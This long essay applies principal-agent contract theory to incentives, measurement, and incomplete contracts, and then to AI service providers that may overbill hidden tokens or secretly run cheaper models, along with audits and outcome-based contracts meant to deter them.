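The agent may also have overlooked something that could happen to the project. Auster (2012), in *Asymmetric Awareness and Moral Hazard*, gives the example of a manager who has never considered that the firm might have to recall a product. If the owner keeps quiet, she can write a contract that pays him nothing after a recall, and he won't ask to be compensated for that risk. If she tells him, she can use the recall as evidence of carelessness.

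In the renegotiation example, the agent's incentive contract costs 2.50 on average. Suppose a recall happens 1% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he does not. If the principal doesn't tell him about the possible recall, the expected cost falls to 2.48. Telling him, and paying nothing after a recall, reduces it to 2.34, because the threat of losing his pay provides much of the incentive that the riskier bonus otherwise would. If the probabilities are 20% and 25% instead, the contract costs 2.00 if the principal doesn't tell him and at least 2.25 if the principal does. Auster proves more generally that the principal gains by revealing an event if it is sufficiently unlikely when the agent works hard compared with when he doesn't. She also finds that competition between principals can lead them to reveal everything, since each can attract the agent by revealing what the others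 have left out.

### An agent with a mistaken picture of the work

Carroll's floor also depends on the principal and the agent agreeing about what each action is likely to yield. Suppose the agent has a half share and a free shortcut that he thinks will yield 60 but that really yields 20. He expects to earn 30 from it, so he abandons the known action. The principal makes 10, which is below her floor of 25.

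*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) examines a principal who knows how the task actually works and an agent who acts on a different model of it. The task has several steps, and the agent's action at each step affects where the next one starts. For each action, the principal looks for the cheapest payments that would make the agent choose it. She calculates the expected cost using the true probabilities but checks incentive compatibility using the agent's. She then picks the action that leaves her with the most after payment.

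In the bonus example, if the agent overestimates the chance of success from working as 0.9 instead of 0.8, a principal who knows this can cut the bonus from 50 to 40 and keep 64 on average instead of 56. If the agent puts the chance at only 0.6, he needs a bonus of 100, which would leave her 16 on average, so she should offer no bonus and keep 48.

Yılmaz and colleagues find the optimistic pattern in simulations of small, randomly generated tasks. On average, the principal promised higher payments when the agent's beliefs were wrong, but she paid out less than she would have to a well-informed agent, and the mistaken agent ended up with less than he expected. So an agent's mistake need not hurt the principal, provided she knows what it is.

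### Learning from repeated contracts

A principal who does not know the agent's mistake may be able to work it out. In the simulations, she started with 300 pictures of the work, each equally likely to be the agent's. In each of 200 rounds, she drew one, offered the contract that would be best if it were correct, watched what he did, and updated the probabilities by Bayes' rule. She consistently identified his picture when each round had three steps, but with only one step she sometimes settled on a wrong one, because he rarely or never encountered the situations that would have distinguished it from his. If his picture was not on her list, she was not guaranteed to settle on any, although she lost less when the list contained close substitutes.

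This evidence has little bearing on hidden action, because the principal sees every action the agent takes and only the agent's beliefs are hidden. The paper has no theorem about how fast the principal learns, and it leaves hidden actions to future work.

Learning from outcomes alone is slower. Dütting and colleagues report bounds for a principal who offers a contract in each round and sees only the result. Her loss is the profit she misses by not using the best fixed contract. With linear contracts, she needs about eight times as many rounds to halve her average loss per round. If she considers every possible schedule and there are ten outcomes, the lower bound implies that halving it can take about 4,000 times as many. Linear contracts are easier to learn because a share slightly above the best one costs her only slightly more, whereas a small change to a complicated schedule can switch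 the agent to a much worse action.

In this set-up, she learns which contract pays best without finding out what the agent does, though she can sometimes infer a little about that too. Suppose she has paid a half share on many jobs and output has averaged 70. The agent has been paid 35 a job on average and could have netted 25 from the known action, so whatever he does costs him at most 10. When she adds this to what she knows, Carroll's formula gives a best share of about 0.38 and a floor of 27, compared with a half share and a floor of 25 when she started. If his options stay the same, she can also forecast a profit of 35 a job under the old contract. If he discovers a new shortcut, that forecast may fail, but both floors still hold.

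### Relying on a floor

Theorists can reply that a principal usually needs to know only whether hiring the agent is better than her alternative, not what he will do. If she could make 20 by doing the job herself, a floor of 25 is enough for her to decide to hire him. If she could make 30, the floor isn't enough, and she has to form some view about which unknown actions are likely.

Carroll makes a similar point when he discusses why linear contracts are so common. People who write contracts may be unable to describe their situation precisely, let alone work out the best terms. He suggests they may settle for a contract that performs reasonably well across a range of rough descriptions, and compares this with what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough.

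The reply is convincing where its conditions hold. Small mistakes about costs lower the floor without eliminating it. If the known action costs the agent 36 instead of the assumed 25, a half share still guarantees the principal 14. In the original bonus example, by contrast, raising the cost of work from 20 to 25 made the agent stop working and halved the principal's profit. Under a linear contract with no negative outcomes, the principal also never loses money on a job, because she pays out only a share of what comes in. She can still make no profit on a particular job, since the guarantee of 25 is an average.

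However, the principal can rely only on a result, not on how the agent achieves it. An accountant's client who receives half of an unexpectedly large tax refund may care a good deal about how the accountant obtained it. The floor applies only to the output that determines the agent's pay. If a shortcut that yields 52 also damages something the contract does not measure, the principal can end up with less than 25 without the measured results showing it.

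## The objection that contracts reach only measured work

A share of output protects a principal only if the contract measures everything she cares about, and it usually measures only part. A homeowner can check when a contractor finishes her kitchen, but she can't easily measure his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine what happens if she pays for the part she can measure. They start by asking why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive, while commercial construction contracts often do.

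### How a bonus draws effort away

Suppose the contractor spends s hours on speed and c hours on care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, so suppose also that he will work 32 hours without extra reward. After that, x extra hours cost him x²/10. He is indifferent to how he divides his hours between speed and care. The kitchen is worth 10√c + 10√s to the homeowner. The contractor takes the job if it leaves him at least 30 better off.

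If she pays a flat wage of 30, he works 32 hours and doesn't mind how he splits them between the two kinds of work. She asks for 16 hours of each, which makes the kitchen worth 80 and leaves her 50 after his wage.

Now suppose she adds a bonus for each hour he spends on speed, which she can infer from the finishing date. An hour spent on care takes the same effort and earns him nothing, so he moves all his hours to speed, however small the bonus. With a larger bonus he works more hours, but he still spends none of them on care. Her best bonus is about 0.8, with a small salary to make up the rest of his pay.

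| Arrangement | Hours of care | Hours of speed | Value of kitchen | Pay | Homeowner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 16 | 16 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Tiny bonus for speed | 0 | 32 | 56.6 | 30 | 26.6 |
| Bonus of 0.8 for speed | 0 | 36 | 60 | 31.6 | 28.4 |
| Both kinds of work visible | 18.9 | 18.9 | 86.9 | 33.3 | 53.6 |

The flat wage costs the homeowner 3.6 compared with the first best, and the bonus costs her 25.2. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured work, no bonus on the measured part beats a flat wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. The homeowner's kitchen keeps some value without care, so a bonus could be better if care mattered little enough. For example, it would be slightly better if care were worth 2√c instead of 10√c.

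Under the flat wage, though, the contractor is indifferent between ways of spending his 32 hours, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he then follows the principal's wishes. In the original bonus example, the principal could break such a tie by paying slightly more. The homeowner can't, because she has no measure of care to base pay on. If the contractor finds fast work even slightly more pleasant, he neglects care under the flat wage too, and she keeps only 26.6. Her forecast therefore depends on his willingness to do as she asks when he has no financial reason to.

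Most tasks compete less completely than these. When the principal can measure one task exactly and the other not at all, the best bonus equals the value of an extra unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Suppose another hour spent on tested skills is worth 10 but displaces half an hour of teaching pupils to reason, which is worth 12 an hour. The best bonus is 10 − 6 = 4. If teaching pupils to reason is worth 24 an hour, the formula gives 10 − 12 = −2. A teacher could easily lower test scores to escape a penalty on good ones, so the best practical bonus is zero, even if the tests are perfectly accurate. If work on tested skills makes it easier to teach reasoning, the bonus should be more than 10.

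The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), a survey written for the two economists' Nobel prize, describes field experiments that fit this account. When Chinese factories introduced piece-rate bonuses, output rose but quality fell. Teachers who earned more for higher test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the tests, but there was little sign that they taught the subject more or better.

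### Measures that diverge from value

A measure can also count things that have no value. Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that a contract based on a measure other than the principal's objective generally fails to achieve the first best, even if the agent does not mind risk. The size of the loss depends on how closely the measure follows the objective.

Suppose a new account is worth 12 to a bank if it is genuine and nothing if it is fake, but the bank counts both. Opening g genuine accounts costs a branch manager g²/2 in effort. Opening f fake ones costs him f²/2, partly because he dislikes doing it. If the bank pays a bonus of b for every account, he opens b of each kind, and the bank and the manager together gain 12b − b².

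A bonus of 12, the full value of a genuine account, produces no joint gain, because the genuine and fake accounts together cost as much as the genuine ones bring in. The best bonus is 6, which yields a joint gain of 36, half of the 72 available if the bank could tell genuine accounts from fake ones. If the bank's checks removed half of the fake accounts from the count, the best bonus would rise to 9.6 and the gain to 57.6.

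A bank that understands its managers can forecast the fake accounts as accurately as the genuine ones, so the loss is a shortfall it can foresee. But if the bank trusts its own count, it will see twelve new accounts at a bonus of 6 and conclude that the scheme works twice as well as it does. A longer record would not correct the mistake, because the count always includes the fakes.

Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo. The bank measured its branch managers' sales daily and tightened their goals, and some managers opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million. By the end of 2016, it had paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees and the chief executive had left. Holmström thinks the damage to the bank's reputation cost far more than the fines.

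The management scholar Steven Kerr had described the pattern in a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Holmström cites it when discussing school testing, where the distortion can become fraud. An investigation in Atlanta found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers.

### Events the contract does not cover

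The homeowner at least knew that she wanted care. Suppose the contractor opens a wall and finds a rotten beam that neither of them expected. He can replace it, tell her about it, or cover it up. The contract mentions only cabinets and a price, so she has no agreed action to compare with what he does. She also could not have worked out in advance whether the pay would make the right action his best choice.

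Economists call such a contract incomplete. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Oliver Hart developed the theory of incomplete contracts with Sanford Grossman and John Moore. A contract may be incomplete because there are too many possible events to foresee or describe, or because the parties cannot prove in court what they both saw happen. For example, a company that hires a researcher to develop a new technology cannot specify the invention in advance and may not be able to prove afterwards how good it is.

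Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole objected that the parties do not need to describe every event. If the parties can foresee what the possible outcomes would be worth to them, they can agree on a procedure in which each later reports what happened, with payments that make honest reports the best choice. Hart and Moore replied that in complex enough situations the procedure can fail if the parties cannot commit not to renegotiate. Aghion and colleagues later found that such procedures perform well only under very strong assumptions about what the parties know about each other's knowledge.

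The Academy considers this debate unsettled, but adds that real contracts do not contain these procedures. The second point matters more to the homeowner, because her contract does not deal with the beam, even if some elaborate contract could have.

In later work, Hart and Moore suggest that a contract also shapes what each side feels entitled to. An agent who gets less than he thinks he deserves may respond with what they call shading, which is doing slightly worse work in ways the contract does not prevent. Compared with a rigid contract, a flexible one makes it easier to agree on what to do about the beam but leaves more room for one side to feel cheated. The Academy reports that laboratory experiments by Hart and others support the idea.

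### What fills the gap between people

Businesses often rely on contracts much less than the theory would suggest. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) reports interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers often exchanged printed forms without reading the conflicting terms on the back. One packaging manufacturer audited samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 60% to 75% of them each year had no agreed terms or no binding contract, even though it could not resell packaging printed with a customer's design.

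The parties often ignored the contracts they did have. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to cancel freely if they covered the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to lost profit. When a dispute arose, the two sides usually worked out a solution by telephone because, as one purchasing agent put it, "one must behave decently". Contract disputes between private parties made up less than 5% of the civil cases filed in US federal courts in fiscal year 1961.

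Macaulay found it widely accepted that people should keep their commitments in almost all situations and that a firm should make a good product and stand behind it. Other pressures supported these norms. Salespeople who had to face angry customers pressed their own factories to deliver. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years. Some buyers sent suppliers' top managers a report card, and purchasing agents gossiped about sellers who let them down.

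Macaulay warns that his choice of companies may have biased the results. Informal enforcement was also easier because most of the products had standard specifications and buyers could test them on arrival. A buyer who detected a bad delivery could punish it by going elsewhere, which is harder when the poor work is hidden behind a kitchen wall. Even casual agreements usually settled what the seller would deliver and at what price, and the norms mostly dealt with what happened when something went wrong.

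### When a promise enforces itself

An agent who expects to deal with the same principal again has a reason to keep a promise that no court would enforce. Suppose the contractor works regularly for a landlord. He can gain 40 by covering up a rotten beam, but she will discover it before the next job and never hire him again, which costs him 10 in every later period.

How much that loss matters to him depends on his discount factor, δ, the value he places today on receiving 1 in the next period. Losing 10 in every later period costs him

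10δ + 10δ² + 10δ³ + … = 10δ/(1 − δ).

He keeps his promise if this is at least 40, which means 10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 40. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10δ ≥ 40 − 40δ, so δ must be at least 0.8. More generally, δ must be at least the gain from cheating divided by the sum of that gain and the loss per period, here 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8.

The discount factor also includes the chance that the relationship will continue. If the contractor values next period's money at 95% of today's but has only an 80% chance of more work from her, his effective discount factor is 0.76, and he covers up the beam. A contractor on his last job before retirement has no future work to lose.

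If the landlord has only an even chance of ever discovering the beam, the agent's expected loss halves and the required discount factor rises to 0.89. Reputation would lower it to 0.67 if a second landlord also heard about the beam and stopped hiring him, because he would then lose 20 per period. But if he lost only the first landlord's work and could replace it after five periods, his loss would be about 37 even at a discount factor of 0.9, too little to stop him.

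The principal's promises must pass the same test. In the original bonus example, she keeps 56 on average if she pays 50 for success, and 48 if she offers no incentive. If no court could verify success, she could keep the 50 by denying it. The agent would then stop working for bonuses, and she would lose 8 in every later period. Her promise is credible only if her discount factor is at least 50/58 (about 0.86). *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) analyses such agreements in general and finds that the need for self-enforcement limits the pay a principal can promise, and that when effort is hidden, the best agreements use just two levels of pay.

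Better formal measurement can make informal promises harder to keep. Suppose a new measure lets the principal earn 52 under an ordinary contract if trust breaks down. She then loses only 4 per period by breaking her promise, and the required discount factor rises to 0.93. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) finds that accurate measures can also help by making the relationship more valuable, which gives the firm more to lose. But it also shows that no informal promise can survive if the formal measures are close enough to perfect.

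A high enough discount factor makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the landlord expects the contractor to cheat and never plans to rehire him, he loses no future work by cheating, so he cheats, as she expected. To predict whether he will be honest, she therefore needs to know what they expect of each other as well as the payoffs.

### How much credit the contract deserves

Watson (2021) points out in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* that almost all contracts rely on a combination of outside enforcement and self-enforcement. A principal who has had good results from people may therefore give her contracts too much credit. The homeowner expects the contractor to work carefully for a flat wage, tell her about the beam and come back if a cabinet door falls off. Her contract may give him no financial reason to do any of this. He may do it because he takes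 pride in his work, wants her to recommend him, or would be ashamed not to. If so, the same written terms could produce much worse results from an agent without those motives. Some critics raise this worry about AI models.

Defenders of the standard view can reasonably treat reputation as another incentive and include it in the calculation, as with the 0.8 threshold. But they originally claimed that the principal can forecast the agent's behaviour because she chose the incentives. Although she chose the bonus, she did not choose how much he values the future, who would hear about his mistakes, or what he would be ashamed of, and she may have only a rough idea of any of these.

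### Choosing pay, job design and ownership together

Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves argue that a principal can respond to the distortion by changing more than the pay. She can also decide which tasks go together in a job, what else the agent may do, and who owns the assets he works with.

Suppose the homeowner could hire one part-time worker for speed and another for care. Each would work 16 hours without extra reward, need a gain of 15 to take the job, and face the same cost for extra hours as the contractor did. She pays the careful worker a flat wage and gives the fast one a bonus of about 1.1 an hour, which raises his hours to about 21. The bonus no longer draws effort away from care, because the fast worker isn't responsible for it. She keeps about 53, compared with 50 under the contractor's flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, under their assumptions, even two identical workers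 should specialise, with one taking the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest.

The principal can also restrict competing activities. An employee on a fixed wage loses no pay by spending office hours on private business, so his employer has reason to forbid it. A salesperson on a high commission loses income when he wastes time, so he needs fewer rules. Holmström argues that in firms that cannot measure performance well, many of the bureaucratic rules people complain about serve to limit competing activities.

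Ownership can reward work that is hard to measure directly. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King ran some restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. Strong rewards for current sales could lead a salaried manager to let the restaurant deteriorate. They are less likely to have that effect on a franchisee, because he benefits if the restaurant keeps its value.

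Ownership also helps when the parties cannot write down what they want. Suppose a researcher's effort, a, produces an invention worth 12a to the company and 6a to another buyer, and costs him a²/2. If the company owns whatever he invents, it can take the result without paying more, so he has no financial reason to work. If he owns the invention, he can threaten to sell it elsewhere. With equal bargaining power, the company pays him halfway between the two values, or 9a, so he chooses an effort of 9. Together they gain 67.5, out of a possible 72.

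These solutions have limits. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their analysis exaggerates how freely a principal can divide up tasks, since a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed. The homeowner, for example, may not be able to make one worker responsible for hanging a cabinet door quickly and another for hanging it carefully. She also has less freedom than a large employer to set the terms, because the contractor has other clients and uses his own tools.

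Ownership can also strengthen the wrong incentive. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes an analysis by Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny of public services such as prisons, whose quality is hard to specify in a contract. A private contractor who controls the service has more reason than a public manager to improve quality, but also more reason to cut costs, and typically cuts them too far. The more those cuts damage quality, the stronger the case for keeping the service publicly owned.

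## The view that contracts work for AI services when the provider is the agent

An AI provider is in some ways easier to predict than a kitchen contractor. It is a company that wants revenue and has to pay for chips and electricity, so the assumption that it responds to money is easy to justify. The principal is the client, who sees her request, the answer and the bill, but not which model produced the answer or how much computation it used.

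Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that current prices give the provider reasons to exploit this. The provider earns more from long answers if users pay per token (a word or part of one), and more from answers that cost little to produce if they pay a flat subscription. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, whose performance on complex engineering tasks had declined. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and it worked at a medium effort level by default. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think these changes benefited the provider at users' expense. However, the changes also made answers faster, so profit may not have been the motive. Less thinking also raises profit only under a subscription, because a provider that earns a margin on every token would earn less.

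The client did not choose these incentives. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the principal in contract theory usually designs the contract, whereas AI providers set their prices unilaterally. The client can still forecast the provider's behavior from its price list, but the forecast may be unfavorable to her.

### Cheaper models and longer bills

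*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a provider can profit from what the client cannot see. It can inflate the quantity she pays for or lower the quality. Suppose a provider charges 5 per thousand tokens for a model that costs 3 per thousand to run. On a job of 10,000 tokens, it earns 50 − 30 = 20. If it secretly runs a model that costs 1 per thousand, it earns 50 − 10 = 40. If it runs the original model but reports 12,000 tokens, it earns 60 − 30 = 30. If it does both, it earns 60 − 10 = 50.

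Overstatement is hardest to notice with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Providers often hide this working but charge for it. Sun and colleagues measured 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every visible one in four OpenAI models of the time, so at least 96% of the billed output tokens were hidden. They also trained small neural networks to predict how much working a different model, DeepSeek-R1, would produce. The predictions came within 25% of the true number less than a third of the time, so a client has little basis for calling a bill too high. *CoIn* (2025) proposes an outside audit that needs the provider's cooperation. The auditor would check the count against coded fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and check separately that the working is relevant to the task.

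A provider that charges by the token can overcharge even for text the client can read, because the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of "Damascus", which a model might produce as two tokens and a provider might report as four. They simulated a dishonest provider that reported only splits its model could plausibly have produced. Over 600 prompts, it could overcharge users of a small Llama model by up to 11.2% when the model was free to choose unlikely tokens, but by only 0.28% under the strictest setting they tried. These figures estimate how much a provider could overcharge, and no real provider was caught doing so.

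One proposed remedy is to charge by the character. A price that adds up token by token provably removes the incentive to misreport how the text was split into tokens only if it depends on the characters in the text. But a provider paid by the character still earns more from a longer answer.

### What audits can and cannot detect

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for padded answers in 15 commercial services. They sent each question in two versions, one with an added prompt to write at length. That prompt lengthens a normal service's answers much more than those of a service that already pads them. In trials on four open-weight models, the method detected padding 85.1% of the time on average, with false alarms below 2%. It flagged seven of the 15 commercial services.

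At that error rate, chance would explain fewer than one of the seven. However, Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed intervention that lengthens the billed answer as padding, even if the provider says it was meant to improve quality. The flags are therefore better evidence of hidden lengthening than of an intention to overcharge. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier audits of commercial gateways, which resell access to models. Those audits found secret substitutions and billing deviations of up to 62.8%.

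Substitution is harder to detect. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested several methods a client might use. A provider can save money by substituting a quantized version of the advertised model, which stores its weights less precisely. The researchers trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from that of their quantized versions, and the classifiers did no better than chance. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told unrelated models apart about 98% of the time. The quantized versions also did almost as well as the originals on standard tests, so a client who can't detect this substitution may not be losing much from it. On a broad knowledge test, for example, the larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%.

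The principal can lose more from a provider that sends only some of her requests to a much weaker model. Cai and colleagues found that a statistical comparison of text samples lost almost all its power when only a fifth of the samples came from the substitute model. *API-TAIL* (2026), which proposes another detection method, treats low substitution rates as both the hardest to detect and the ones that matter economically.

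Coding results illustrate how hard it can be for a client to detect that a provider is running a weaker model than the one it sold. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) takes figures for two older Claude models from a public leaderboard. The stronger model solved 61% of the tasks, and the weaker one solved 50% at about 30% of the cost. Suppose a provider sells the stronger model but always runs the weaker one. A client who knows the stronger model's success rate and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm needs about 125 scored tasks for an 80% chance of noticing. If the provider substitutes the weaker model on only one task in five, it still cuts its costs by 14%, and the client needs about 3,000 tasks for the same chance of noticing.

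Honest providers can also fail an audit. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services with random sampling turned off, and none of the answers exactly matched those the same models gave on the researchers' own machines. *API-TAIL* lists legitimate reasons for such differences, including the provider's software, default instructions and sampling settings.

Secure hardware can prove which model ran. In Cai and colleagues' test, it reduced throughput by less than 3% on a busy server and by 15% when the server handled one request at a time. The provider has to agree to install it, and the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Clause for Concern* that strategic misreporting of the model had not been officially acknowledged, so there is stronger evidence that providers have an incentive to misreport than that they do it.

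### Paying a share of measured quality

A client who cannot verify the model can pay for results instead. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, calculate what she should then expect. In their contract model, a provider that spends x tokens on a task delivers quality

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)).

M is the quality the model would approach with unlimited tokens, such as the percentage of problems it would solve, and k measures how quickly it gets there. Each token costs the provider c. Suppose each point of quality is worth 1 to the client and she pays the provider a share α of it. The provider keeps adding tokens until the next one earns it no more than it costs:

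αMk e^(−kx) = c

The calculation is easier with τ = c/(Mk), which Sreenivas and Larson call the activation threshold. A provider whose share α is τ or less spends nothing, because even the first token costs more than it earns. Above τ, the provider stops when e^(−kx) = τ/α, so it delivers quality M(1 − τ/α). The client keeps (1 − α)M(1 − τ/α), which is highest when α = √τ. Delivered quality is then M(1 − √τ).

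With M = 90 and τ = 0.04, her best share is √0.04 = 0.2.

| Provider's share | Delivered quality | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 54 | 48.6 |
| 0.20 | 72 | 57.6 |
| 0.30 | 78 | 54.6 |
| 0.50 | 82.8 | 41.4 |
| 1.00 | 86.4 | 0 |

A provider that kept the full value of its work would choose a quality of 86.4, which is the first best. The client can work out before she signs that she will get 72. The 14.4-point difference is therefore a shortfall from the first best, and the provider does not deviate from the contracted action.

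In monetary terms, the client would keep 74.8 if she could see the tokens and pay only what they cost, so hidden action costs her 17.2. Half of that goes to the provider as rent, and the other half is lost because the provider uses only half as many tokens as the first best requires. Sreenivas and Larson note that the rent and the loss are equal only because of the curve they assume.

### When the provider can switch models

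Suppose the provider can also run a cheaper model, with M = 60 and τ = 0.01. At a share of 0.2, it would earn 8.6 from the stronger model and 9.6 from the cheaper one, so it runs the cheaper one. A client who doesn't know about this option gets a quality of 57 instead of 72 and keeps 45.6 instead of 57.6.

When its share rises past about 0.26, the provider switches from the cheaper model to the stronger one, and the quality it delivers rises from about 58 to about 76. A client who knows about both models should offer a share slightly above that threshold, which leaves her about 56. If she aimed for the cheaper model instead, her best offer would be a share of 0.1, and she would keep 48.6. The provider's option to switch reduces what she keeps by little more than 1 if she knows about it and by 12 if she does not.

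Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with pairs of open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They measured how accuracy on mathematics problems and general exam questions rose with the number of tokens. Their curve fitted well once they allowed for a start-up period in which a model uses tokens without producing correct answers. They then had a learning algorithm play the provider. In each of 2,000 rounds, the algorithm received a random share, and it learned by trial which model to run and how many tokens to allow.

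On mathematics, the theory predicted a switch between the two Llama models at a share of 0.367, and the algorithm switched at 0.409. Most other results were also within about 15% of the prediction. Where the theory predicted that one model would always be more profitable, the algorithm learned to use only that model. A second algorithm, acting as the client, settled on a share close to the best one.

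The results support the theory's description of quality and cost. They are weaker evidence about companies, because Sreenivas and Larson programmed the algorithm to maximise the provider's earnings and chose most of the models' relative costs so that a switch would occur. The small errors also matter near a threshold. A client who paid the Llama provider exactly 0.367 would have got the weaker model, so she would do better to pay somewhat more than the theory recommends.

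### Paying for a closer look

A noisy measure of quality makes good work more expensive to obtain, as in the bonus example, where the rent rose with the chance that an idle agent succeeds. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that let the client improve the measure when that is worth the cost. She starts with a cheap signal, such as the length of an answer or the results of a few software tests. The contract specifies which signals she will follow up with a more expensive inspection and what she will pay after each result.

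They tried this on published evaluations of three OpenAI models' answers to 805 prompts, assuming that an answer is worth $2 to the client if it beats a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the client inspects only answers of up to 250 characters and pays $0.47 for each one that beats the reference. She pays $0.03 for each longer answer without inspecting it. The provider then does best to run GPT-4o, the most expensive of the three models, and the client keeps $1.00 per answer on average. This is 14% more than she would keep under the best contract in which inspection does not depend on the answer's length.

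The forecast assumes that the provider chooses only among the three models. A real provider could also tell a cheap model to write longer or shorter answers, so Carroll's objection about unlisted actions applies to a contract that depends on length.

Software tests give a signal that is harder to manipulate. In a second study, Saig and colleagues used results from six OpenAI models on 500 real programming problems. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for extra tests on code that had passed all the initial ones. At a higher price, it called for extra tests only on code that had failed all the initial ones, and at a still higher price, it called for none.

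Inspection can also cost the client her entire gain. Suppose good work is worth 2 to her and costs the provider 1, bad work is worthless to her and costs the provider nothing, and she can tell them apart only through an inspection that costs 1. She pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which leaves her no gain. Under an ordinary linear contract with a free measure of output, she would always keep some of the gain.

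Random inspection seems to avoid the problem because a very small chance of inspection is enough if the stakes are high, as with Holmström's rare checks. But the principal could always cut her inspection costs further by inspecting less often and promising a larger payment for passing. Saig and colleagues rule this out by assuming either that she can't commit to a probability of inspection or that an inspection can only reduce the payment. Under either assumption, a best contract exists.

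Saig and colleagues prove that even approximating the best contract is computationally intractable in general, though not when the provider has only a few models to choose from. Garbuz and colleagues consider a small number of models typical for AI-written code.

### Clients who can leave at any time

Contracts for a fixed number of tasks fit AI services poorly, because clients can usually cancel a subscription or stop sending requests at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that this freedom can destroy the provider's incentive.

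Suppose the client pays for each success but leaves after the first, as she might if she wanted a single theorem proved. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it runs. If one attempt by the weaker of the two Claude models from the leaderboard costs 1, one by the stronger costs 3.36. On average, the stronger model needs 1/0.61 = 1.64 attempts to succeed, at a total cost of 5.5, while the weaker one needs two, at a total cost of 2. The provider therefore runs the weaker model, however large the payment.

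Paying only if every task succeeds has the opposite weakness. If the client leaves after the first failure, the provider is never paid, so it has no reason to run the stronger model.

In Velasevic and colleagues' solution, the client pays a fixed amount, B, when she leaves if her results are at least as likely under the stronger model as under the weaker one. To check this, she keeps a running ratio of the weaker model's likelihood to the stronger model's, which starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.50/0.61 = 0.82 and each failure by 0.50/0.39 = 1.28. She pays if the ratio is 1 or less when she leaves, which in this example means that at least 55.5% of the tasks succeeded.

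B must be large enough to cover the extra cost of the stronger model, whatever rule she uses for leaving. If she leaves after the first success, the provider is paid only when the first attempt works. The stronger model raises the chance of that from 0.50 to 0.61 and costs 5.5 instead of 2, so B must be at least 3.5/0.11, or about 32. The provider then runs the stronger model, but its expected pay is about 19 for work that costs it 5.5. The contract makes the provider predictable, but she pays a large rent because the two models' results are so similar.

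An honest provider also goes unpaid 39% of the time in this example. The client can reduce this risk by accepting a less favourable record, but she then has to raise B. If she does not know how the weaker model performs, she can calculate a similar score against a service level the provider has promised.

A contract designed to deter one substitution may also deter others. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to make a provider run Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under that contract, the provider also preferred Sonnet 4.5 to every other Claude model on the leaderboard. In general, a contract is not guaranteed to deter other substitutions, even when the substitute is both worse and more expensive.

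All of this assumes that the client can get the provider to accept her terms. Velasevic and colleagues say that she needs enough bargaining power or other clients to negotiate alongside her. They also say that they leave out competition between providers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that in a market with a few dominant providers, only large clients could negotiate payment by results. They also see signs that payment by results could spread because clients like it. Amazon's 2026 guidance on the economics of AI agents, for example, suggests paying a recruitment service for each successful candidate it screens and each hire.

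### If the quality score is wrong

These contracts rely on a score the client can trust. Sreenivas and Larson use questions with known answers and assume that checking an answer is free. A client who wants a summary of medical records has no answer key and may rely on another AI model to judge the result.

A biased judge can make the contract fail without the client noticing. In the example with two models, suppose the judge scores the cheaper model's work a third too high, so that its best possible score is 80 although its true quality never exceeds 60. The provider now prefers the cheaper model at every share, even if it receives the full measured value. At a share of 0.26, the client expects the stronger model and a quality of 76.2. She sees a score of 77.7 and concludes that the contract is working, but the true quality is 58.3. More data would not reveal the problem, for the same reason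 that a longer record did not reveal the bank's fake accounts.

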